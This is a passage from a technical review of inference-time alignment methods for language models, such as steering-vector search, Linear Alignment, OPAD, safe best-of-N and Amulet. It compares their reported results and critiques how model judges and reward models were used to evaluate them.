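3. Subtract from each score the average of the other K − 1 scores, so that better-than-average responses have positive values.
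4. At every position, move the vector towards the tokens of the better responses and away from those of the worse ones.
5. Pull each vector back according to the penalty, and start the next round.

After N rounds, the method returns the response with the highest reward from any round.

The look-ahead comes from step 4, which gives every token in a response credit for the final score, including a first token that earned nothing by itself. In the two-token example with a reward of 1 for success, the expected gradient in the first round is 0.20 for the logit of B, the first token, and 0.09 for the logit of the good second token. The search therefore raises the first token's logit more than the second's, whereas an update on immediate reward leaves the first token's logit unchanged.

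The vectors depend on the prompt and the position, but not on the words already written. This is enough in the example, because the same change to the second token's logits is correct after both A and B. If the good word after A were the bad word after B, no single vector for the second position would work for both. Steering usually can't reproduce the tilted distribution, so Entesari and colleagues look for the steered policy closest to it.

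The penalty is the local variance approximation of the KL divergence, which is the Fisher quadratic from the derivation of the closed-form update, averaged over texts from the base model. The first round already samples from the base model, so estimating the penalty requires no additional responses. It also doesn't require building the Fisher matrix, because the product of that matrix and a steering vector can be computed directly as Wᵀ( p⊙v − p·(pᵀv) ), where W is the weight matrix of the final layer, p is the vector of token probabilities, v is the change in the logits, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

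### What the penalty leaves out

The penalty adds up the effect of each vector on its own token, but changing a token also changes which texts the later vectors act on. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of the whole-response KL divergence splits exactly into two parts:

gradient for u_t = E[ F_t(u_t) · u_t ] + E[ ∇ log π_u(y_t) · L_t ]

Both averages are over responses from the steered policy. F_t is the Fisher matrix at the steered distribution, and L_t is the log-ratio of steered to base probability, summed over all tokens after t. The first part is the direct effect on the current token. The second measures whether choosing this token leads to texts where later steering causes more or less divergence.

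The second part is hard to estimate from a few samples because L_t varies widely between responses, and MISVO omits it. In the two-token example, suppose the second token already has its full tilt and the first is still at ½ each. The direct part for the first token is then zero. The omitted part is 0.25 × (0.07 − 0.51) = −0.11 for the logit of B, so a move towards B would reduce the total divergence. The rewards in MISVO's rollouts would still push the first token towards B, but its penalty doesn't account for the 0.44 nats that choosing B saves at the second token.

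How much the omission matters depends on the size of the vectors. Write ‖u_s‖ for the length of the vector at position s, and B_W for the largest factor by which the final layer stretches any vector. The distance between MISVO's penalty gradient and the true KL gradient is then at most

3B_W³ · ‖u_t‖² + √V · B_W³ · ‖u_t‖ · Σ_{s<t} ‖u_s‖ + B_W³ · Σ_{s>t} ‖u_s‖²

where V is the vocabulary size. The first term covers the change in the Fisher matrix at the current token, and the second covers the use of texts from the base model instead of the steered one. The last term covers the omitted part of the gradient. Halving every vector halves the penalty gradient and cuts this bound to a quarter, so for short enough vectors the approximation is accurate.

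The vectors in the experiments are fairly long. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, their combined length at the end of the search was about 340, or roughly 15 per position if the response uses all 512 tokens. Entesari and colleagues state that their guarantee is local and doesn't cover large interventions or errors that accumulate over many rounds, so the evidence for the penalty at this scale has to come from the experiments.

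### Results against best-of-N

The experiments tested four models on questions from Reddit (the SHP dataset), with a small reward model scoring the responses. They also tested three of these models on 120 programming problems (MBPP+), where the score was the percentage of unit tests passed. The comparison included best-of-N and AISP, an earlier method that also searches for steering vectors by sampling. Every method generated the same number of responses per prompt. The table gives the best score found, averaged over three runs. For AISP on the programming problems, it gives the better of two settings.

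| Model and task | Responses per prompt | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B, Reddit | 256 | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Reddit | 256 | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, Reddit | 1,024 | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4 14B, Reddit | 1,024 | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B, code | 256 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, code | 256 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 1,024 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

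Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO beats best-of-N in six of seven settings and ties in the other. It also has the highest average overall in six of the seven, counting the tie. For the smallest model on the Reddit questions, the average reward within each round rose as the search went on, so the steered policy itself was improving. Best-of-N draws every response from the same distribution and improves the result only through selection.

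On the Reddit questions, the same reward model guides the search and scores the result. MISVO raises this score more efficiently than best-of-N does, but being better at exploiting the reward model's errors would produce the same gains. Unit tests are harder to exploit, but the search on code also uses the tests that decide the final score. The gains on code, 2 to 4 percentage points, are also not much larger than the variation between runs.

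A separate test with the 1.2B model on 100 of the Reddit prompts measured divergence by summing the KL divergence at each token of texts that the base model had written.

| Method | Reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Steering with a direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
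| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | not measured |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by more than two-thirds relative to steering without a penalty, with no apparent reduction in reward. The small differences in reward are uncertain, since scores varied by about 3 points from prompt to prompt. Penalising the length of the vectors kept the policy very close to the base model but gave a lower reward than best-of-256. The comparison tested each penalty at only one strength, so other strengths might change the order.

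MISVO's divergence of 47.5 nats is still large. By a standard bound, best-of-256 diverges from the distribution it samples from by at most log 256 − 255/256, or about 4.5 nats. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because MISVO's divergence was measured on texts from the base model and the bound applies to the selected responses, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that MISVO gets its extra reward by moving much further from the base model than best-of-256 does.

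It also takes far more computation than a single-step update. Prompt contrast needs two forward passes for each token of the answer, while generating 256 responses of similar length needs 256. The experiments with larger models used 1,024 responses. MISVO must also compute gradients, uses more memory than either baseline, and has to start over for each new prompt.

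## Judged comparisons with prompting, fine-tuning and best-of-N

The mathematics shows what a single-step update maximises, but not whether anyone prefers the resulting answers. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing Linear Alignment with fine-tuning and best-of-N on the same two models. GPT-4 Turbo judged which answers were better, and people then judged the same answers.

### The test on helpfulness and harmlessness

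The starting models were Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, both from 2023. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. PPO and DPO trained on all 161,000 HH-RLHF training examples. Best-of-16 and best-of-50 used a reward model to choose among sampled answers. Linear Alignment used only its written principle for general preferences.

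For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo read two answers, wrote a short explanation, and named a winner or a tie. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, in case it favoured one position. The paper does not state how many prompts the test used or how it combined two conflicting verdicts.

Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that Linear Alignment won, tied and lost.

| Opponent | Vicuna, GPT-4 | Vicuna, people | Mistral, GPT-4 | Mistral, people |
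|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41/40/19 | 43/37/20 | 33/47/20 | 33/47/20 |
| PPO | 36/38/26 | 34/39/27 | 27/48/25 | 29/45/26 |
| DPO | 39/39/22 | 35/40/25 | 38/45/17 | 35/46/19 |
| Best-of-16 | 34/35/31 | 37/34/29 | 32/41/27 | 34/38/28 |
| Best-of-50 | 38/24/38 | 36/31/33 | 28/48/24 | 27/51/22 |

Gao and colleagues describe the result against the starting Vicuna as a 22% increase in win rate. That figure is the share of wins minus the share of losses (41% − 19%), which I will call the lead. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 61%, 11 points above the 50% that an unchanged model would score.

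Linear Alignment clearly beat the starting model and DPO. It also beat PPO on Vicuna, but was about level with PPO on Mistral and with best-of-50 on Vicuna. The smaller leads are hard to interpret without knowing the number of prompts. If there were 400, a lead of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. The paper also gives three different results for Linear Alignment against the starting Mistral model, with leads of 13, 16 and 19 points, so differences of up to 6 points between methods deserve little weight.

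The DPO baseline was probably weak because DPO learns from the answers in the dataset, and Gao and colleagues note that their starting models already wrote better ones. This problem affects PPO less because PPO trains on the model's own answers. Training DPO on comparisons between answers from Vicuna or Mistral would be a harder test.

### Human votes and reward scores

Three people voted on each pair of answers. Gao and colleagues report that GPT-4's results differed from the human results by at most 4 points, but the table contains larger gaps. On Vicuna, GPT-4 judged 24% of the comparisons with best-of-50 to be ties, while people judged 31% to be ties. Linear Alignment's lead over DPO on the same model was 17 points with GPT-4 as judge and 10 with people. But people also preferred Linear Alignment to the starting model by a wide margin, so that result does not depend on GPT-4's judgments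 alone.

These figures are only totals, so GPT-4 and the human voters could each prefer Linear Alignment on about 40% of prompts and still disagree about which prompts. Agreement on individual pairs would be better evidence that GPT-4 can replace human voters.

In a separate check, a reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored answers to test prompts. PPO and Linear Alignment both raised the scores, with similar distributions, although PPO's scores were more spread out and Linear Alignment may have produced fewer very high ones. Linear Alignment never optimises against a reward model, so it can't have raised its scores by searching for that model's errors.

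### Why best-of-16 wins more often but not head to head

On Vicuna, best-of-16 beat the starting model in 48.7% of comparisons, while Linear Alignment beat it in only 40.9%. In direct comparisons between the two methods, however, Linear Alignment won 34% and lost 31%.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to how GPT-4 judges answers. They argue that two answers sampled from the same model tend to differ in a single respect, which makes it easy to choose between them, while answers from different sources each have different strengths and weaknesses, so GPT-4 judges them more cautiously. If they are right, best-of-N should tie with the starting model less often than Linear Alignment does.

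The explanation fits only some of the results. On Vicuna, best-of-16 and best-of-50 tied 28% and 30% of the time, compared with 40% for Linear Alignment. On Mistral, however, best-of-50 tied more often than Linear Alignment, 50% to 46%. The lowest tie rate in the GPT-4 test, 24%, came from comparing Linear Alignment with best-of-50 on Vicuna, where the two sets of answers came from different distributions.

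Excluding ties, Linear Alignment won 68.3% of its comparisons with the starting Vicuna model, and best-of-16 won 68.0%. Best-of-16 had more wins largely because it had fewer ties, and it also had more losses.

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models, can be used to predict the direct comparison from these results. If one method has *a* wins for each loss against the starting model, and another has *b*, the first should win a/(a + b) of their direct comparisons, excluding ties. The table applies this to Linear Alignment.

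| Opponent | Vicuna, expected wins | Vicuna, actual | Mistral, expected wins | Mistral, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 53% | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| DPO | 62% | 64% | 55% | 69% |
| Best-of-16 | 50% | 52% | 49% | 54% |
| Best-of-50 | 48% | 50% | 48.7% | 54% |

On Vicuna, the results against best-of-N are within about 2 points of the prediction. Linear Alignment does better than predicted in all eight cases, but the cases are not independent, because all four Mistral predictions depend on one measurement, Linear Alignment's result against the starting model. Replacing that measurement with the most favourable of the three published versions raises each prediction by about 2.5 points, but the gap for DPO on Mistral remains large.

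Even a perfectly consistent judge can produce results like these. Suppose that on two of three prompts, the judge ranks Linear Alignment first, best-of-16 second and the starting model last. On the third, it ranks best-of-16 first, the starting model second and Linear Alignment last. Best-of-16 then beats the starting model on all three prompts, while Linear Alignment beats the starting model on only two, but Linear Alignment still beats best-of-16 on two of the three.

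Model judges can be inconsistent, though, preferring answer A to B and B to C, but C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) describes this inconsistency as significant even for GPT-4. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes measuring its degree as well as counting cases, because a simple count treats a near-tie the same as a complete reversal. The totals in the Linear Alignment test contain no such cycle, since both methods beat the starting model, but they don't show whether GPT-4 contradicted itself on individual prompts. Comparing two methods directly is therefore a safer way to rank them than comparing each with a third.

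### The principle prompt as a control

Linear Alignment gives the starting model a written principle and amplifies the principle's effect. Ordinary prompting supplies only the principle, so any benefit over prompting comes from the amplification. Gao and colleagues compared both methods with the starting model, again using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Linear Alignment | Lead | Principle prompt alone | Lead |
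|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | 47/32/21 | 26 | 41/37/22 | 19 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41/40/19 | 22 | 31/53/16 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 37/45/18 | 19 | 28/55/17 | 11 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 34/46/20 | 14 | 26/53/21 | 5 |
| Qwen-14B | 41/49/10 | 31 | 20/64/16 | 4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30/58/12 | 18 | 22/63/15 | 7 |
| Qwen-72B | 32/54/14 | 18 | 16/69/15 | 1 |

On Vicuna, the prompt alone produces about two-thirds of the 22-point lead, so the logit update adds only about a third. On Qwen-72B, the prompt alone has almost no net effect, but the amplified version wins more than twice as often as it loses. The model's response to the principle may be useful but too weak to affect the results without amplification.

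Gao and colleagues attribute the prompt's smaller effect to larger models' more robust responses. They also report that Linear Alignment's win rate falls with size, but the fall is uneven, and the method's lead is largest at 14 billion parameters. The two smaller Qwen models also belong to the later Qwen1.5 series, so the Qwen models differ in more than size.

The paper concludes that Linear Alignment beats the prompted model at every size. The table supports this only indirectly, because it compares each of the two with the starting model and not with each other. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from longer answers.

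### OPAD's comparisons on 400 prompts

Zhu and colleagues ran the missing comparison with OPAD, using a setting that corresponds to a guidance strength of 2 under OPAD's published formula. They tested Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 400 random prompts from HH-RLHF and 400 from a summarisation dataset, again with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Each table cell gives the percentages of comparisons that OPAD won and lost.

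| Opponent | Dialogue, Vicuna | Dialogue, Mistral | Summaries, Vicuna | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.5/29.3 | 42.0/22.3 | 54.3/23.0 | 40.0/32.3 |
| Principle prompt | 35.8/23.5 | 38.3/22.3 | 34.8/26.3 | 38.8/31.0 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 42.5/35.0 | 35.0/20.8 | 53.0/18.5 | 51.0/22.5 |
| Modified Self-CD | 39.8/27.0 | 22.0/18.5 | 33.0/25.8 | 33.0/31.5 |
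| Linear Alignment | 30.8/29.7 | 25.3/25.3 | 37.3/28.0 | 36.0/26.7 |
| PPO | 35.8/42.3 | 26.3/20.3 | 39.8/26.2 | 32.3/19.3 |
| DPO | 37.0/36.8 | 22.0/16.8 | 40.5/19.8 | 35.8/20.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 25.3/36.3 | 30.0/26.3 | 25.5/24.0 | 29.3/36.3 |

OPAD leads the principle prompt by 8 to 16 points in all four tests. This is the most direct evidence that amplifying a principle works better than just stating it, at least for these models.

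Modified Self-CD amplifies the same contrast but subtracts probabilities instead of logits, which gives rare tokens less weight. OPAD scores higher in all four tests, but only its lead on Vicuna dialogue is clearly larger than chance would explain. Subtracting logits is therefore at best slightly better at the strengths Zhu and colleagues used.

OPAD and Linear Alignment tie on dialogue, and OPAD leads by about 9 points on summaries. If Linear Alignment adds the raw difference in logits, both methods apply the same update and can differ only in guidance strength. OPAD's lead would then mean that its guidance strength suited summaries better.

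On Vicuna dialogue, OPAD trails PPO by 6.5 points and is level with Linear Alignment, which led PPO by 10 points in Gao and colleagues' comparison. The most likely explanation is that one group trained a better PPO model than the other. Claims that these methods match or beat fine-tuning therefore depend on how well the fine-tuned model was trained.

Best-of-16 beats OPAD by 11 points on Vicuna dialogue and by 7 on Mistral summaries, while the other two results are close. Unlike OPAD, it needs a reward model, here trained on preference pairs from both tasks, and it generates sixteen answers for each one it returns. These results favour best-of-16 when a good reward model and the extra computation are available.

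Zhu and colleagues also tested other model sizes on dialogue, using Llama-3-70B as a cheaper judge. OPAD's lead over the principle prompt was 16 points on Vicuna-7B, 21.5 on Vicuna-13B and 8 on Vicuna-33B. On the newer Llama 3 models, which had already been through extensive preference training, the lead fell from 16 points at 1 billion parameters to 3 at 8 billion. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models already follow the prompt well and have less to gain, but the Linear Alignment results imply that amplification helps larger models more. The effect of size is unsettled because the OPAD comparison, though more direct, stops at 33 billion parameters and uses different models.

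### What GPT-4's verdicts measure

The dataset covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but in the prompt that Gao and colleagues print, the judge is told only to compare how well the assistants follow the user's instructions and how helpful their answers are, with no mention of harm. In one of their examples, a user asks how to start drama between other people. The starting Vicuna model advises against it and gives tips for avoiding it, the PPO version lists ways to do it, and the Linear Alignment version refuses. The judge has no guidance on how to weigh a refusal against a harmful answer that does what the user asked.

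The judge's criteria also overlap with the principle, as both include staying on topic. Gao and colleagues based the principle on GPT-4's description of what people like, so a model that follows it more closely is likely to score well with GPT-4, whether or not users benefit. The human votes reduce this concern because they show similar leads without depending on GPT-4.

Long, detailed answers can also look better than they are. The judge prompt instructs GPT-4 to ignore length, but the principle calls for added background. In one example, a user asks who owns the Hubble Space Telescope. The Linear Alignment answer is more than twice as long as the starting Mistral model's, and the added material wrongly names the Canadian Space Agency as a partner in Hubble. That agency is a partner in the James Webb telescope. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a general judgement of helpfulness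 can miss this kind of error.

The choice of judge can greatly change the size of a measured effect. On dialogue, OPAD led the starting Vicuna model by 12 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by 27.5 with Llama-3-70B. Its lead over a prompt with five worked examples rose from 7.5 to 29 points. Some of this may come from a different sample of prompts, but chance alone would rarely produce differences this large.

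The ranking can also change when the measure isn't a judge. On Mistral summaries, GPT-4 preferred OPAD to DPO by 15.5 points. But DPO scored 0.27 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries, while OPAD scored 0.18, the same as the starting model. Zhu and colleagues point out that DPO had trained on human-labelled summaries. Neither measure shows which summaries are more accurate.

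A model judge is cheap enough to run on many methods, and it can show which set of answers tends to look better under stated criteria. Its verdicts don't establish that the answers are factually correct, and a single overall verdict doesn't separate helpfulness from safety.

### Best-of-N with a safety limit

More recent work tries to measure helpfulness and safety separately. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, score each answer with

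r − λ · c

where r is the score of a reward model for helpfulness, c is the score of a cost model for harm, and λ determines how heavily harm counts. Best-of-N can then choose the answer with the highest combined score.

Developers usually choose the weight λ on a cost penalty by hand. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) instead starts from a limit τ on the average cost. For each λ, a tilted distribution with reward r − λc solves the KL-penalized objective. The average cost under that distribution never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues estimated this λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled answers each.

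On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, best-of-20 had an average harm score of −3.50 without a penalty, where lower means less harmful. Lowering the average to −4 required a penalty weight of λ = 0.6, and lowering it to −4.5 required λ = 17.4. No value of λ could lower it to −5. Best-of-N can only choose among the answers the model generates, so a heavier penalty eventually stops helping.

One test compared this method with two fine-tuning methods that account for safety, Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO, and with three methods that steer each token with a learned score: ARGS, a version of ARGS whose reward model is trained on partial answers, and controlled decoding with a value function. The test used 1,024 prompts, many about harmful subjects, and separate reward and cost models scored the answers.

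By those scores, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the inference-time methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and nearly as harmless. Safe-RLHF did best overall, and all three token-level methods were less helpful than the starting model. GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10. Safe-RLHF again came first and best-of-20 was about level with SafeDPO, but controlled decoding did much better than by the other scores.

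The test shows that best-of-N is still a strong baseline in 2026 and that changing each token is not enough to beat it. The test included neither Linear Alignment nor OPAD, so it doesn't show whether best-of-20 would beat a prompt contrast.

For best-of-20, GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with λ, even though the cost model's scores did. For the token-level methods, its harmlessness ratings improved as λ rose. Across methods and settings, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT tends to merge the two into a single impression of quality, and they recommend the specialised models for measuring the trade-off. That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations alone can't establish which scores are closer to human judgement. The specialised models also come from the developers of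 Safe-RLHF, the method that scored best, and could share some of its weaknesses.

### SDA: letting a judge set the strength

In the Linear Alignment test, the step size was the same for every prompt. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, let a judge decide how much each prompt needs. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question without the alignment instruction.
2. GPT-4.1 gives that draft a score S, up to a maximum of 100.
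3. A formula turns the score into a factor a = 2 · [ 1/(1 + exp(1 − 100/S)) − ½ ], which is 0 for a perfect draft and approaches 1 for a very poor one.
4. The model writes a new answer. At each token, the software adds k · a times the prompt contrast to the prompted log-probabilities, where k is a fixed whole number.
5. It lowers the sampling temperature where the prompted and unprompted distributions differ most, then draws the token.

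Step 4 is prompt guidance with a strength of 1 + k · a. With k = 2, a draft that scores 50 gives a strength of about 1.9, and one that scores 90 gives 1.1. Lowering the temperature in step 5 scales up all the logits, including the base model's, and so favours tokens that are already probable.

Xia and Deng tested eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Vicuna, Llama 2 and versions of Qwen trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Their "win rate" is wins minus losses as a share of all cases, the same measure as the lead in the earlier tables. The figures below are average leads over the unmodified models. The last column leaves out cases they classed as gibberish or irrelevant.

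| Test | All cases | Readable cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in conversations | 81.7 | 88.3 |
| Reasoning about dialogues | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| Harmful questions (BeaverTails), helpfulness | 37.7 | 51.6 |
| Harmful questions (HarmfulQA), helpfulness | 46.8 | 57.6 |
| Harmful questions (BeaverTails), harmlessness | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Harmful questions (HarmfulQA), harmlessness | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Misleading questions, honesty | 28.4 | 30.0 |

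The paper's headline gains are 64.4% for helpfulness, 30% for honesty and 11.5% for harmlessness. Each figure matches the more favourable of two averages, which is the average over readable cases for helpfulness and honesty, and the average over all cases for harmlessness.

Excluding unreadable answers can hide damage caused by the method itself. Xia and Deng attribute these answers to the base model, but if only the unmodified model had produced them, excluding them would remove SDA wins and shrink its lead. On Vicuna-13B, the exclusion instead raises SDA's helpfulness lead on BeaverTails from 7.8 to 60.1. The excluded cases must therefore include SDA losses or ties amounting to at least a third of all comparisons. This suggests that many of SDA's own answers were unreadable, as can happen when guidance is too strong.

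The other baseline is Aligner-7B, a model trained to rewrite other models' answers. SDA beat it by wide margins in helpfulness and honesty but was about level with it in harmlessness. GPT-4.1 judged all the comparisons, and its scores of the drafts also set SDA's guidance strength. SDA therefore used information about the judge's preferences that neither baseline had.

In a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the guidance step without the temperature change led the unmodified model by 57.9 points in helpfulness, 25.9 in honesty and 5.3 in harmlessness. With the temperature change added, the method led the guidance step alone by 17.9 points in helpfulness and 5.7 in honesty, but trailed it by 2.1 in harmlessness. These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of amplification, because the unmodified model had no alignment instruction. Setting a to 0 would have provided the control, since SDA's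 guidance step then reduces to ordinary prompting.

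## Tests on personal preferences

Most people want helpful answers, so a developer can collect comparisons once and train one model for everybody. But a personal preference, such as for short answers, belongs to one person and may last for only one conversation. The PPO and DPO baselines learned from 161,000 examples, while few users will rate more than a handful of answers. Even with enough ratings, the developer would have to train and store separate weights, or at least a separate adapter, for each person. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Amulet, add that preferences change with culture, context and time, so the training would also go out of date.

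A written principle avoids these problems, but an ordinary prompt does too. The tests therefore have to show that amplifying a description works better than just including it in the prompt.

### Matching an answer to a described user

Gao and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, starting with 60 questions from real users in five areas such as diet and career planning. For each question, they prepared four contrasting descriptions of people who might ask it. GPT-4 used these as examples to extend the set to 1,000 questions with 4,000 descriptions, and wrote an answer to suit each description. They then removed near-duplicates, which left 536 questions.

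In one question, a user asks which exercises to include in a quick morning workout. The user may be a busy professional who wants high-intensity intervals, a yoga enthusiast, someone who prefers low-impact exercise, or a runner who wants to add strength training. The answer for the professional lists burpees and squat jumps, and the one for the yoga enthusiast lists sun salutations. The model receives one of the four descriptions, picked at random, with the question and all four answers, and has to choose the best answer. Only the answer GPT-4 wrote for that description counts as correct, so guessing would score 25%.

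| Model | Description in the prompt | With Linear Alignment | Extra questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 66.1% | 77.2% | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.1% | 67.0% | 54 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 59.1% | 63.7% | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53.8% | 57.1% | 18 |
| ChatGPT | 76.6% | not tested | |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | not tested | |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies in the five areas. These accuracies fit a total of 548 questions rather than 536, and Zhang and colleagues also give 548 for the same dataset. Calculated this way, Mistral's starting score is 65.1%, and its gain is 12 points instead of 11.

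With Linear Alignment, Mistral scores only three questions higher than ChatGPT, 423 against 420. Gao and colleagues say this takes Mistral beyond ChatGPT, but the improvement over Mistral's own prompted score is much more convincing.

The two Llama 2 chat models gained the least. Gao and colleagues suggest that extensive training on general helpfulness and harmlessness made these models less able to follow individual preferences, but they leave testing this hypothesis to later work.

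### What choosing an option shows

Gao and colleagues interpret the score before amplification as the model's ability to adapt to a preference, and the score after amplification as its ability to understand the preference. On this reading, the models often recognise what a user wants but do not act on it strongly enough.

The format of the test could also explain the gains, which would make them less impressive. Even without a description of the user, a model favours some options, perhaps because one answer is sensible for most people or because the model tends to pick the first letter. Since the test chooses the user at random, these biases don't help identify the correct answer. Amplifying the description reduces their influence on the choice.

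For example, suppose a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 when it has no description. Adding the description then multiplies the odds of the third option, the correct one, by four.

| Guidance strength | A | B | C (correct) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no description) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 (description in the prompt) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

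Ordinary prompting still selects A, while a strength of 2 selects C. At very high strengths, the contrast alone determines the choice, regardless of the base model's probabilities. This is harmless here because every option is already a fluent and reasonable answer. When a model writes its own answer, the base probabilities also contain the grammar and the facts, so overriding them is much riskier. The size of the gain and the best step size from this test may not carry over to writing.

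Recognising that sun salutations suit a yoga enthusiast is easier than planning a routine for one, because planning also requires the model to come up with suitable content. GPT-4 was told not to reuse words from the descriptions when generating the answers. This removes the simplest shortcut, matching words, but many answers are still easy to match to their descriptions. GPT-4's own score of 91.1% may be inflated too, since it wrote most of the material. No one with the described preferences confirmed that the designated answers were the best ones.

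### Amulet's 64 settings

Zhang and colleagues tested Amulet on written answers. They combined four models, four sets of questions and four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting) into 64 settings. One set came from the personal-preference dataset, but they used only its questions, not its descriptions of users. The preferences tested are therefore general styles, each applied to every question.

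The main score was the instruction-following rating from ArmoRM-8B, a reward model that rates several qualities separately. Amulet had the highest average score in 75% of settings, Linear Alignment in 20%, beam search in 3% and ordinary prompting in 2%. Beam search here followed 16 candidate continuations at once and kept the most probable.

The size of the gap depends on the model, which a count of wins doesn't show. The scores below are averages over the 16 settings for each model, calculated from the published results.

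| Model | No preference | Preference in the prompt | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Settings in which Amulet is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.348 | 0.364 | 0.436 | 0.523 | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.331 | 0.349 | 0.390 | 0.415 | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.356 | 0.365 | 0.408 | 0.415 | 69% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.358 | 0.378 | 0.408 | 0.411 | 56% |

Amulet and Linear Alignment both clearly beat ordinary prompting on all four models, which is better evidence for amplification than the multiple-choice test. But Amulet's advantage over Linear Alignment is large only on Llama-3.1-8B, and on Qwen2-7B it is 0.003.

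One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues tuned three of Amulet's four parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, by comparing scores for the creative preference. Amulet then did best on that model, and best on that preference, where it won 94% of settings. Because Amulet's iterations only raise the guidance strength, these parameters may set a strength that suits Llama-3.1-8B but is too high for some other models.

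The results for Qwen2-7B support this. When the preference was for verbose answers, Amulet averaged 0.30, the model without any preference 0.31 and Linear Alignment 0.32. An appendix covers four more preferences, for sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex answers. For complex answers on Qwen2-7B, Amulet scored 0.36, the model without the preference 0.38 and Linear Alignment 0.40. Across these four preferences on Mistral and Qwen2, Linear Alignment scored higher in 19 of 32 settings and Amulet in 9, with 4 ties. On Llama-3.1-8B, Amulet scored higher in all 16 settings. Including the additional preferences would have made the headline figure less favourable to Amulet.

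The largest improvement was for sycophantic answers, where Amulet raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.34 to 0.61. The score measures how well answers follow the instruction, so a gain in sycophancy counts as much as any other gain.

In direct comparisons on the personal-preference questions, GPT-4o chose Amulet over Linear Alignment 62% of the time on Qwen2-7B, although the two methods' average scores from the reward model on the same questions were almost equal (0.413 and 0.408). Amulet did worst on the verbose preference according to the reward model, but on the concise preference according to GPT-4o.

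These results also count against the idea that general preference training makes a model less responsive to individual preferences. Llama-3.1-8B, which had extensive preference training, gained the most from both methods. Linear Alignment improved on prompting by similar amounts on Llama-2-7B and Mistral. The small improvement on Llama 2 in the multiple-choice test may have more to do with how those models choose between answer letters than with their preference training.

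On very small models, amplifying a prompt's effect can give worse results than using the prompt alone. With the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, ordinary prompting beat both Linear Alignment and Amulet for creative and verbose answers. On the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Amulet beat Linear Alignment for all four main preferences, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average.

### OPAD and assigned roles

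Zhu and colleagues tested a different kind of preference, in which the principle assigns the model a role, such as an experienced researcher. Their main set of questions covers academia, business, entertainment and literature. They sampled 400 prompts and had Llama-3-70B compare the answers. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that OPAD won and lost.

| Model | Role in the prompt | Linear Alignment | Modified Self-CD |
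|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 30.3/22.8 | 38.0/20.3 | 35.3/34.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 56.0/7.5 | 35.5/19.5 | 39.5/35.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.5/15.3 | 30.8/24.3 | 45.3/29.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 39.5/12.5 | 25.3/21.8 | 30.5/29.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.8/12.0 | 25.5/19.5 | 28.8/31.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.5/11.0 | 17.5/16.0 | 23.3/27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0/15.0 | 20.0/17.5 | 31.0/21.0 |

The first column contains the strongest evidence in any of these tests that amplification improves on ordinary prompting. On Vicuna-7B, OPAD leads ordinary prompting by 48.5 points, compared with 16 on general dialogue with the same judge. On Llama-3.1-8B, the leads are 20 and 3. A model with thorough preference training already tends to be helpful, so a principle about being helpful changes little. Its preference training did not teach it to write like a particular researcher or poet, so amplification can add more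 there.

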